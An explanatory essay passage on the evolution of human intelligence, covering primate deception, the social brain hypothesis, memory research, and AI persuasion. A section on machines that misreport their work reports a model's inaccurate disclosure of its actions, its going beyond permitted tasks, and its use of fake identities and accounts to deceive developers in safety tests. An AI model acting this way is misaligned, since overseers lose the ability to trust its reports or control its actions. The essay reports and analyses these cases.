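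The extinctions are weak evidence for a similar reason. No animal alive 66 million years ago could have stored food for years or seen the asteroid coming, so the impact did not test general intelligence. According to the studies Klotz cites, a broad diet helped animals survive, as did a wide geographic range for groups of related species. Humans eat almost anything and live on every continent, and by his own account they owe that to their intelligence. They are also the only species to have moved an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The asteroid that ended the dinosaurs was much bigger, at some ten kilometres across.

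Klotz also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. This is a real disadvantage, but the threats that mammals face today come largely from people who hunt them or clear their land, so the finding partly measures how fairly clever animals fare alongside a more powerful species.

His argument about self-destruction is harder to dismiss, because the length of the human record does not refute it. For nearly all of their 300,000 years, people had no means of killing everyone. They have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and the absence of a catastrophe in that period is even weaker evidence about the next thousand years than 300,000 years of foraging.

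## Deception and social rivalry, from 1966 to 2026

Pinker's cognitive niche theory attributes human intelligence mainly to contests with prey and edible plants, while an older theory attributes it to contests within the group. Prey adapt slowly to a new trick, but a rival may see through it within a week and respond with another. Each gain in cunning would therefore put pressure on everyone else to catch up. On this view, human intelligence evolved as people deceived each other and learned to detect deception, and power over the rest of nature was a by-product.

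In 1966, after studying lemurs in Madagascar, the primatologist Alison Jolly argued that social life came first and shaped the intelligence that developed within it. Lemurs are much worse than monkeys at handling and learning about objects, yet many of them live in lasting groups much like those of monkeys, so group life can't depend on a monkey's level of intelligence. Later work on deception and social rivalry built on her argument.

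In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested why it might have done so. He had watched wild mountain gorillas, whose days seemed to demand little thought because food grew all around them and they had few predators. Yet apes in laboratories could solve hard puzzles. Humphrey concluded that apes need their intellect mainly for dealing with one another. He compared social life to chess, in which each player has to plan against an opponent who is also planning and has different aims. Because the opponents belong to the same species, cleverness that helps one animal win soon becomes the standard that the others have to meet.

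Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected this line of research in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), named after the Renaissance writer who advised princes on when to break their word. The Machiavellian hypothesis covers forming alliances, tracking rank and lying. Of these, Byrne and Whiten set out to count instances of deception.

### A young baboon screams

They had seen a case among baboons in South Africa. Paul, a juvenile, came across an adult female, Mel, who was digging up a corm, the swollen underground stem of a plant. Young baboons are rarely strong enough to dig corms out of hard ground. Paul looked around, and no other baboon was in view. He then screamed, as a young baboon does when an adult attacks it. His mother, who ranked above Mel, came running and chased Mel away, and Paul ate the corm.

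This fits the definition of tactical deception. A scream is normally an honest signal of an attack, but Mel had not attacked, and Paul benefited from his mother's mistake. But Paul could have done this without knowing what his mother would believe. He might once have screamed near a feeding adult out of real fear, found himself alone with the food, and repeated what had worked.

In an experiment in the early 1970s, the psychologist Emil Menzel saw young chimpanzees respond to each other's tricks with tricks of their own. He showed one female, Belle, where he had hidden food and then released her with her group. At first she led the others to it. When a male called Rock began to keep the food for himself, Belle sat on it until he had moved away. Rock learned to push her aside. She then began waiting farther and farther from the food until he looked elsewhere. Rock began to look away or walk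 off, then turn round suddenly as she ran to uncover it.

Contests like the one between Belle and Rock could have enlarged the brain over generations only if the winners left more offspring and that advantage outweighed the burden of feeding a larger brain. No one can observe this directly in human ancestors, so researchers have mostly compared living species.

### Bigger brains, more tricks and larger groups

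Byrne and Whiten asked other primatologists for every case of deception they had seen. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, used these records to compare 18 species, from lemurs to apes. They adjusted the number of reports for how much researchers had studied each species, then compared the result with the size of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. Species with a larger neocortex deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain made a significant difference.

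The University of St Andrews' announcement, *Monkeying around* (2004), presented this as the first evidence that brain size directly benefits social skill. The correlation alone does not show that deception drove the growth of the brain. A neocortex that grew because it helped animals find food could also help them steal food from others.

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had already proposed a broader account, the social brain hypothesis. He argued that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of, so species that live in larger groups need a larger one. In 1992 he compared the average group size *N* of some three dozen kinds of primate with their neocortex ratio *C*, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. The best fit was

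log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ *C*.

The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group size of 148. People usually round this to 150 and call it Dunbar's number. The estimate is very sensitive to the slope. With a slope of 3 instead of 3.389, the formula gives 85. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind (2021) repeated the calculation with newer data and several statistical methods. Their best estimates ranged from 16 to 109, and the 95% intervals together ran from 2 to 520.

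Even if the figure of 150 were reliable, it would not explain most of human power. Modern states coordinate millions of strangers, whose brains are no larger than those of foragers who lived in small bands.

### Diet or company

Alexandra DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham (2017) tested the social account on more than 140 primate species, a far larger sample than earlier studies had used. They compared diet with several measures of social life, including group size, and found that only diet predicted brain size. Fruit eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf eaters of the same body weight. One explanation is that fruit ripens at different times in different places, so animals have to remember where to find it. Another is that fruit contains more usable energy than leaves, so fruit eaters can more easily support a large brain, whatever they use it for.

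Later studies have mostly found that both diet and sociality play a role in primate brain size. According to *Why big brains?*, diet appeared in every best-fitting model, but whole-brain volume also increased with two measures of sociality. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.

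Researchers disagree partly because they measure the brain differently. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life tended to correlate with the absolute size of the brain or neocortex, and diet with brain size relative to the body. Deaner's comparison of primates suggests that absolute size is the better guide to problem-solving, which gives supporters of the social account some reason to prefer it.

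The relative importance of social and foraging challenges may also vary between brain regions. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* compared two regions that primates use for planning and self-control. It used the distance a species travels each day as a rough measure of how hard its food is to find, and population density as a rough measure of how demanding its social life is. Both measures mattered about equally for the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, but density had no significant effect on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

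The social account explains brain size less well outside the primates. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) examined 1,886 bird species and found that social bonds and territorial behaviour were related to brain size, but in directions that do not support the social brain hypothesis. How birds forage and develop after hatching had clearer effects.

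The newest evidence is more favorable to the hypothesis. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) reports that primates tended to evolve larger bodies first and larger brains later. In monkeys and apes, the brain then kept growing beyond the size expected for the body. The paper links this extra growth to social skills because the regions that changed most are active in social thinking. This evidence is indirect, since the paper infers the cause of the growth from the brain regions involved.

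*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a weakness that all these comparisons share. If brain size and group size are correlated, large groups may have favoured large brains, or brains that grew for some other reason may have made larger groups possible. What enlarged the brains of other primates also may not have enlarged the human brain.

### A model of four kinds of problem

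In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead simulated the causes. In their model, each female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain uses more energy, at rates measured in real people, but holds more skills, which she uses to obtain energy. She faces four kinds of problem, in proportions the researchers varied. For each mix, they calculated the brain and body sizes that would evolve, then looked for the mix that produced sizes closest to those of modern humans.

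| Kind of problem | Share in the best fit | Effect of a larger share on the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological: one individual against nature | 60% | Larger |
| Cooperative: two partners against nature | 30% | Smaller |
| Competition between groups | 10% | Usually smaller, but larger relative to the body |
| Competition between individuals | about 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how quickly extra skill stops paying |

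The last row counts against the Machiavellian hypothesis. Rivalry between individuals can enlarge the brain in this model, as Humphrey expected, but it produces bodies smaller than those of modern humans because clever rivals make energy hard to get. With somewhat more rivalry, growth may no longer be worthwhile, and females put their energy into reproducing early. Arms races between groups can collapse in the same way. Cooperation makes brains smaller because each partner can rely on the other's skills instead of acquiring her own.

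The shares are estimates from fitting a model, and nobody has measured how ancient people divided their time among such problems. González-Forero and Gardner adjusted three independent shares to best match two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. The chosen mix also gave roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they had set some of the model's other values by hand to match human growth. For Neanderthals, the best fit was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say they know of no data to check either set of shares against.

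The model also leaves out much of what Byrne and Whiten had in mind. Its females reproduce without males, so nobody competes for mates, and skills are useful only for obtaining energy. Deceiving a rival to gain rank or a mating, as a chimpanzee might, would have no benefit in the model.

In a later version of the model, described in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), the brain expands as a by-product of selection for fertility, which casts doubt on the idea that it grew because selection favoured larger brains. Survival is constant in this version, so the only way to leave more descendants is to have more ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg. When the environment is challenging and people can keep learning useful skills as they grow up, the genes that increase the number of these follicles also enlarge the brain. The result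 depends on the assumption of constant survival, which may not hold because a larger brain might well help a person stay alive.

The social account is therefore weaker than it looked in 2004, though no one has refuted it. Some form of social life probably helped shape primate brains, but the evidence that deception in particular did so comes mostly from one collection of anecdotes.

### Why liars need honest company

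Even if rivalry did enlarge the human brain, deception could not have produced the human era by itself, because lying works only on someone who is listening. Suppose that acting on a true message gains the listener *b*, acting on a false one costs *c*, and ignoring messages gains nothing. If a share *p* of messages is true, a listener who acts on all of them gains on average

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

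This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 80%. If only 79% of messages are true, listeners do better by ignoring everyone, so liars gain nothing either.

The threshold can also be very low, which helps explain one of the best-documented tricks in monkeys. Brandon Wheeler (2009) put bananas on platforms for wild capuchins. Low-ranking monkeys gave nearly all the false predator alarms, and some ate while the dominant animals fled. If heeding a true alarm is worth 99 bananas to a capuchin, because it might save its life, and heeding a false one loses it one banana, the threshold is 1%. Listening would then be worthwhile even if 98 alarms in 100 were false. For most of what people tell one another, the benefit of heeding a true claim doesn't exceed the loss from heeding a false one by nearly as much. A farmer who plants what a neighbour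 recommends can lose a year's food if the advice is false, and may gain only a slightly better harvest if it is true.

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of three strategies. Cooperators help others unless they recognise them as cheats. Open cheats never help. Deceivers never help either, but they hide it, which lowers their own payoff by *d*. In one example from the paper, giving help lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the receiver's by 1.5, so each individual gains 1 per round when everybody cooperates. If cooperators help even known cheats 20% of the time, and a deceiver hides its cheating 80% of the time, the deceiver receives help in 84% of rounds. This raises its payoff by an average of 1.26 per round, so it does better than a cooperator as long as *d* is below 0.26.

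Deceivers then multiply until there is nobody left to deceive. They still lose *d* by deceiving but gain nothing from it, so open cheats do better, and cooperation disappears. McNally and Jackson found that deceivers and cooperators could coexist only if deception worked less well as it became more common, for instance because cooperators learned to spot it. Even then, cooperation had to remain frequent enough for the gains from deceiving to make up for *d*.

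They also tested their idea on 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 for whether its members form coalitions, share food and help care for others' young. More cooperative species had more reports of deception. Once the analysis included cooperation, neocortex size no longer had a significant effect, contrary to what Byrne and Corp's result suggests. Most of the deception records came from Byrne and Whiten's collection, and McNally and Jackson warn that such anecdotes are open to bias. For example, a primatologist who believes apes are cunning may notice more deception among them.

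Humans are an extreme case of both habits. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, note that deception is rarer in nature than honest communication, but its extensive use is a hallmark of human thinking. With language, people can lie about things that are far away or long past, which a baboon can't do by screaming. Yet most people are honest most of the time. When Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how often they had lied in the past day, the average was 1.65 lies, and 60% reported none. Liars may under-report, but even a handful of lies a day would leave well over 80% of a person's statements true.

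Deception does fairly well on the difference test but poorly on the other two. Baboons, capuchins and chimpanzees all deceive, so the ability is probably much older than *Homo sapiens* and cannot by itself explain farming or industry. If everyone lost the ability to lie tomorrow, armies would lose the advantage of surprise, but farms and power stations would keep running and might need fewer locks and auditors. Shared fictions such as money would also survive, because they depend on agreement, not deception. If the Machiavellian hypothesis about the brain is right, removing social rivalry from the distant past might have mattered much more.

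### Deceiving oneself

Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, proposed in 1976 that natural selection might favour people who deceive themselves. A person who lies knowingly has to remember the truth, invent a story and hide any nervousness, and the strain may show. Someone who believes the falsehood avoids that strain. McNally and Jackson add that people may punish a sincere mistake less harshly than a deliberate lie.

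Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) found some support for this in an experiment. Participants took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those participants became more overconfident about their scores than the rest, before they had met anyone to convince. More confident participants also tended to be more persuasive.

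People are poor lie detectors, which is a problem for the theory. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of more than 200 studies and found that people distinguished lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If people detect deliberate lies only slightly better than by guessing, believing one's own lies adds little protection. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel replied in 2011 that most of these studies involve strangers and trivial lies, whereas our ancestors lied to people who knew them well and could question them.

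If Trivers is right, rivalry does not always make minds more accurate. Humphrey's chess player wins by seeing the board clearly, but a self-deceiver gains by misjudging at least part of his situation. For example, a person who overestimates his own strength might attract allies through his confidence and then lose the fight.

### Machines that persuade

Persuading people means changing what they think or do, and unlike deception, it doesn't require misleading them. The best recent experiment on machines measured persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations.

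Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI for around 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary people, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

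| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament top performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed and shortened its messages from an average of 294 words to 55.

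The AI was therefore better mainly because it could say more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far participants changed their minds. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by giving information, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do by reading their partner's motives, the skill that the Machiavellian hypothesis emphasises.

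False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones. Participants whose partners made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to (a correlation of 0.05). An inaccurate claim isn't necessarily a lie, and some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. But listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones can't provide the check that cooperation depends on in McNally and Jackson's model, so someone else has to provide it, such as the company that trains the system.

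A fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid to talk to strangers by text, and people may be harder to persuade when they can close the window or when a friend is arguing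 the other side.

### Machines that misreport their work

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some of them, it did not accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave a second reason: the model did not reliably stay within the tasks it had permission to do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will investigate the cause and still use the same base model for later versions.

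Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had also found deception in GPT-6 Astra, the model underlying the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautioned that the model might have behaved differently if it had not recognised that it was in a simulation.

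Calling this tactical deception raises the same problem as Paul's scream. A report on finished work is normally honest, and a false one misleads the person who reads it, but what the model gains is less clear. If its training rewarded reports that sounded successful, the model could have learned to produce them without anything like an intention to mislead, just as Paul could have learned that screaming brings food. Jain's account and the press reports don't settle whether the model had such an intention.

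For the person relying on the report, the honesty threshold is the same either way. If an accurate report saves an hour of checking and a false one causes four hours of repairs, relying on unchecked reports saves time overall only if more than 80% of them are accurate. If people give such systems larger jobs, the damage from a false report may grow faster than the time saved by an accurate one. If a false report loses 99 times as much time as an accurate one saves, the threshold is 99%.

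## Memory inside and outside the brain, from 1972 to 2026

Lying, catching liars, hunting, cooking and most other human skills depend on memory. Some researchers think a change in memory set humans on a different course from other animals, but they disagree about which kind of memory changed. Some point to memory for one's own past, others to the ability to hold things in mind, memory for the order of events, or records outside the brain. An animal or a person can be good at one of these and bad at another, so each claim needs its own evidence.

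### Remembering yesterday and imagining tomorrow

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory from semantic memory, which is general knowledge. People use semantic memory to know that Paris is the capital of France, and episodic memory to recall getting lost there. Tulving later argued that people also use episodic memory to picture their own future, and that only humans have this ability.

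Some of Tulving's best evidence came from a man known as K.C., who suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. K.C. kept his vocabulary and could still play chess, but he could not recall a single event from his life. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. did not know, and he described the same blankness he felt when he tried to think about the day before. Demis Hassabis and colleagues (2007) found something similar in people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories. When asked to imagine a scene such as lying on a beach, most gave much poorer descriptions than healthy people.

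In the same year, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued that episodic memory probably evolved because it supplies the material for imagining future events. Reliving the past helps an animal survive only if it changes what the animal does next. This could also explain why people misremember details so often, since picturing new events by recombining pieces of old ones doesn't depend much on exact copies. They saw no good evidence that other animals could imagine future events in this way.

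The best-known evidence against them comes from birds. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let western scrub-jays hide peanuts and wax worms, which the birds prefer when fresh. Some of the jays had learned that worms rot. These birds looked for worms four hours after hiding them, but for peanuts after 124 hours. The researchers had removed the food beforehand, so the birds could not smell it and had to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) taught jays that they would get breakfast in one room but not in another. When the birds could store food in the evening, they put more in the room without breakfast.

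Suddendorf and Corballis replied that knowing what happened, where and when is different from remembering it. For example, people know when and where they were born but don't remember it. Suddendorf and Corballis also suspected that the jays' skill was limited to storing food, whereas people use the same foresight to plan weddings and wars. The second reply is testable, but the first is much harder to test because a jay cannot report whether it relives anything.

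The evidence from apes is mixed. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) found that bonobos and orangutans sometimes took away a suitable tool and returned with it as much as 14 hours later to get food. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* describes a chimpanzee, trained to communicate with symbols, who led a caretaker to a hidden item after 16 hours. But the chimpanzees in the paper's own experiment failed to combine what, where and when, and found food by associating it with particular places. Gema Martin-Ordas and colleagues (2010) had more success with several species of great ape, who tended to choose frozen juice after five minutes but a grape after an hour, when the juice would have melted.

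Simple learning might explain even the successes. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, point to computer models in which anything that regularly leads to food becomes rewarding in itself. An animal that learns this way may hold on to a tool because it has come to like having it, without imagining a future meal. Such models reproduce results from experiments on planning and food storing.

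Human foresight is clearly broader than any that researchers have found in other animals. Farming depends on it, since people who eat all their grain in winter have nothing to sow in spring. But people everywhere have foresight, so it is probably at least as old as their last common ancestors, who lived well over 100,000 years before the first farms. Like general intelligence, foresight may have been necessary for farming, but it does not explain why farming started when it did.

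### Ayumu and the students

A young chimpanzee once appeared to beat university students in a test of working memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa at Kyoto University had taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In a harder version, published in 2007, five numerals appeared in random positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath.

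Ayumu, who was about five, got roughly 80% of trials right when the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds. He did about as well at 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen. The students also scored about 80% at 650 milliseconds, but only about 40% at 210 milliseconds.

However, Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extensive practice, after which they matched his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two students who clearly outperformed him, and concluded that there was no evidence that chimpanzees have a better spatial memory than humans. Ayumu's performance still makes it hard to argue that humans are far better at remembering a display they have only glimpsed. But he may not be typical, since his mother did worse on the same task.

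Other tasks suggest a wider gap. The anthropologist Dwight Read estimated that chimpanzees can keep only about two things in mind while working on a problem. To crack a nut, for instance, a chimpanzee must coordinate the nut, a hammer stone and an anvil, and some wild chimpanzees never learn to do it. The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and the archaeologist Thomas Wynn proposed that a genetic change improved human working memory fairly late in evolution, which made complex plans and tools possible. Their proposal has the same problem as Klein's theory of a sudden genetic breakthrough, because even a late improvement would have come long before farming.

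### Red then green, or green then red

Ayumu saw all the numerals at once. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) therefore set such tasks aside in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, which examined whether apes can remember which of two things came first.

Other animals find it surprisingly hard to tell sequences of stimuli apart. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected results from 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In a typical experiment, a pigeon got food for pecking after a red light followed by a green one, but not after green then red or the same colour twice. Rats can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands to tell two sequences apart. Ghirlanda and colleagues found no clear difference between species in how fast they learned.

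People find the same tasks easy. The first three rows below, from Ghirlanda and colleagues, give the number of trials for each sequence. The last row, from Lind and colleagues, gives the number for all trials combined.

| Animals | Trials and accuracy | Humans on the same kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Finches | 300–800 trials, 80–90% correct | 6–8 trials, 90–98% correct |
| Macaques | 400 trials, 70% correct | 30 trials, 90% correct |
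| Pigeons | 1,000 trials, 85% correct | 25 trials, over 95% correct |
| Bonobos | about 2,370 trials, about 50% correct | about 22 trials, 79% correct |

The finches did worse even though the sequences were made of syllables from finch song, which the human participants did not know. Pigeons see colour better than people do, so poor eyesight can't explain the pigeons' results either.

Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that animals don't store the order at all. In their model, each stimulus leaves a trace of strength *m*, which grows towards 1 while the stimulus is present and fades towards 0 afterwards:

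d*m*/d*t* = *r*₁(1 − *m*) while it is present,

d*m*/d*t* = −*r*₂*m* once it has gone.

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates of growth and fading. An animal responds to how strong the traces are when the sequence ends. Suppose both rates are 1 per second and each light stays on for one second, with no gap between lights. The table below shows the resulting traces, and its last column gives the straight-line distance between each pair of traces and the pair left by red then green.

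| Sequence | Trace of red | Trace of green | Distance from red–green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Green, green | 0 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Green, red | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Red, red | 0.86 | 0 | 0.89 |

The smaller the distance between two sequences, the harder it should be to tell them apart. An animal should therefore confuse red–green most often with green–green and least often with red–red. Pigeons and dogs do make errors in this order. Across 68 sets of results, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

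The data for the 2017 paper included no direct test on great apes, so Lind and colleagues ran one with four bonobos. A screen showed one colour for a second, then either a different colour or the same one again. The bonobos had to press the left button after one particular sequence and the right button after any other. In their last 120 trials they averaged between 46% and 52% correct on each sequence, no better than guessing.

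One bonobo, Kanzi, scored between 61% and 63% on every sequence over the whole experiment, but he could have done so without any memory for order. After a wrong answer, the computer repeated the same sequence until the bonobo got it right, and Lind and colleagues included these repeats in the scores. An animal that guessed on each new sequence and switched buttons after an error would be right on 67% of trials.

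In a separate test, Lind and colleagues varied how long each of two pictures stayed on the screen, to see whether longer exposure left a stronger trace. The durations did not clearly affect which picture the bonobos chose. The bonobos' failure with sequences supports the claim that apes remember order poorly, but the trace model has no direct support in apes.

In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) object that a flashing screen gives an animal no reason to care about order. In their task, an experimenter dropped two things into an opaque tube on top of a box. If a balled-up paper towel went in first, it stopped the reward from falling through into the box. With any other sequence, participants were better off choosing a smaller reward elsewhere. In one version, participants who chose the tube got whatever was in it. In the other, the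 same sequences signalled a reward in a separate box, so the order still predicted the outcome but did not cause it.

Children aged 3 to 11 got 78% right with the physical connection and 52% without it, and adults got 81% and 69%. Without it, children did not catch up until they were 11. None of the three chimpanzees that completed the planned 300 trials of the causal version had passed by then, but one, Masindi, passed after 324. Reindl and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments partly measured whether participants realised that the order mattered, and that people's experience with language, counting and tests helps them realise this.

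One successful chimpanzee is weak evidence, and Reindl and colleagues accept that a large gap between humans and chimpanzees remains. But some human sensitivity to order does not come from school. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* cites an experiment in which seven-month-old infants picked out the pattern in a string of syllables and recognised it in new syllables. Among the kinds of memory researchers have compared, humans have the clearest lead in memory for arbitrary sequences, though experience probably accounts for part of that lead.

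### Why order matters

Word order distinguishes "killer whale" from "whale killer". Order also distinguishes causes from effects, and recipes depend on it. Lind and Jon-And give a simple way to calculate how hard it is to discover a useful sequence of actions by chance. An animal that can perform *m* different actions has *m*^*l* possible sequences of *l* actions. If *r* of them lead to a reward, the animal will need about *m*^*l*/*r* attempts to find one.

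Ten possible actions can form 1,000 sequences of three steps, 100,000 of five steps and ten billion of ten steps. An animal that tried one sequence a minute for eight hours a day would need about seven months to try every five-step sequence. Someone who sees another person perform the right sequence and remembers the order may need only one attempt.

Animals can learn long sequences of actions without remembering them as a whole. Lind and Jon-And describe how a gull that has found crisps in a bag comes to value the bag, and then learns the actions that get it one. An animal that can learn a sequence of five actions one step at a time like this, with ten options at each step, needs about 50 attempts instead of 100,000. The method only works if the animal comes across the later stages often enough to learn their value. Wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to learn to crack nuts, which involves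 about five basic actions.

Lind and Jon-And think memory for order is rare among animals, despite its usefulness, because it gives them too much to learn. An animal that recognises 100 stimuli and responds only to the latest one has 100 situations to learn about. If it also took account of the previous two, it would have a million, most of which would never matter. Animals with short lives would rarely have time to benefit. Humans have long childhoods and can learn from others which sequences are worth remembering.

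No fossil shows when human ancestors acquired this memory. Because all living people appear to share it, it probably existed long before farming, so it explains the timing no better than foresight does. It may do more to explain why humans could build up long recipes and bonobos could not.

### Putting memory on paper

The psychologist Merlin Donald looked for the answer partly outside the brain. In *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991), he proposed that human ancestors first learned to communicate by mime, then acquired spoken language, and finally began to store symbols in pictures, tallies and above all writing. He thought only the first two steps required biological changes. Scientists call a memory stored in the brain an engram, so Donald called one stored outside it an exogram.

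Exograms make up for the weakest points of human memory. Few people can multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, because it requires holding the partial products 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400 in mind before adding them up. On paper, people need to think about only a digit or two at a time. Writing lets them solve a problem that would otherwise exceed their working memory, without making that memory any larger.

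Writing also lets people detect changes that happen too slowly for anyone to see. The Greek astronomer Hipparchus compared his measurement of the star Spica's position with one Timocharis had made about 150 years earlier, and found that the star had moved about two degrees relative to the equinox. The shift is about one degree in 72 years, so an astronomer who worked for 40 years would have seen little more than half a degree, which was hard to distinguish from error with ancient instruments. Hipparchus needed the older figures to discover the shift, but he didn't need a better brain than Timocharis had.

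Writing came too late to explain the start of farming, but simpler records may be older. Some notched bones more than 40,000 years old look like tallies, though no one knows what their makers were counting, if anything. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that small clay tokens, which appear in the Middle East from about 10,000 years ago, stood for quantities of grain and animals. If she was right, farmers began keeping accounts within about two thousand years after the first farms.

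Writing better explains what came later. It preceded industry by more than 4,500 years, and printing with movable type reached Europe about 300 years before the first factories. Engineers could then work from the measurements and drawings of people they had never met. But a large state does not strictly need writing. The Inca governed some ten million people without it, though they kept their accounts on knotted cords, which are also exograms.

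In the formula *P* = *A* × *K*, external records let the stock of knowledge *K* grow while individual ability *A* stays the same. But a record is useless unless people pass on the skill of reading it. Nobody can now read Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, although many tablets survive.

### What language models remember

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, has several things that resemble memory. Its weights are billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and normally leave fixed afterwards. They hold most of what the model has learned about language and the world. Its context window is the text it can process at one time, including the conversation so far. Software around the model can save notes or documents and put them back into the context window when they seem relevant.

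A language model's weights are something like semantic memory, its context window is like working memory, and its saved notes are like exograms. The model mostly lacks a way for past conversations to change its weights.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure how much this matters. They defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divided it into ten abilities worth 10 points each. Three of the ten concern memory. The table gives their scores as of October 2025.

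| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| All ten abilities | 100 | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but only two of those points came from memory. In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks for text but lost points on sound and images. In retrieval, both models produced ideas fluently but scored zero on avoiding made-up answers. Both also scored zero on all the storage tests, which require a model to recall things like the ending of a story the user shared the day before.

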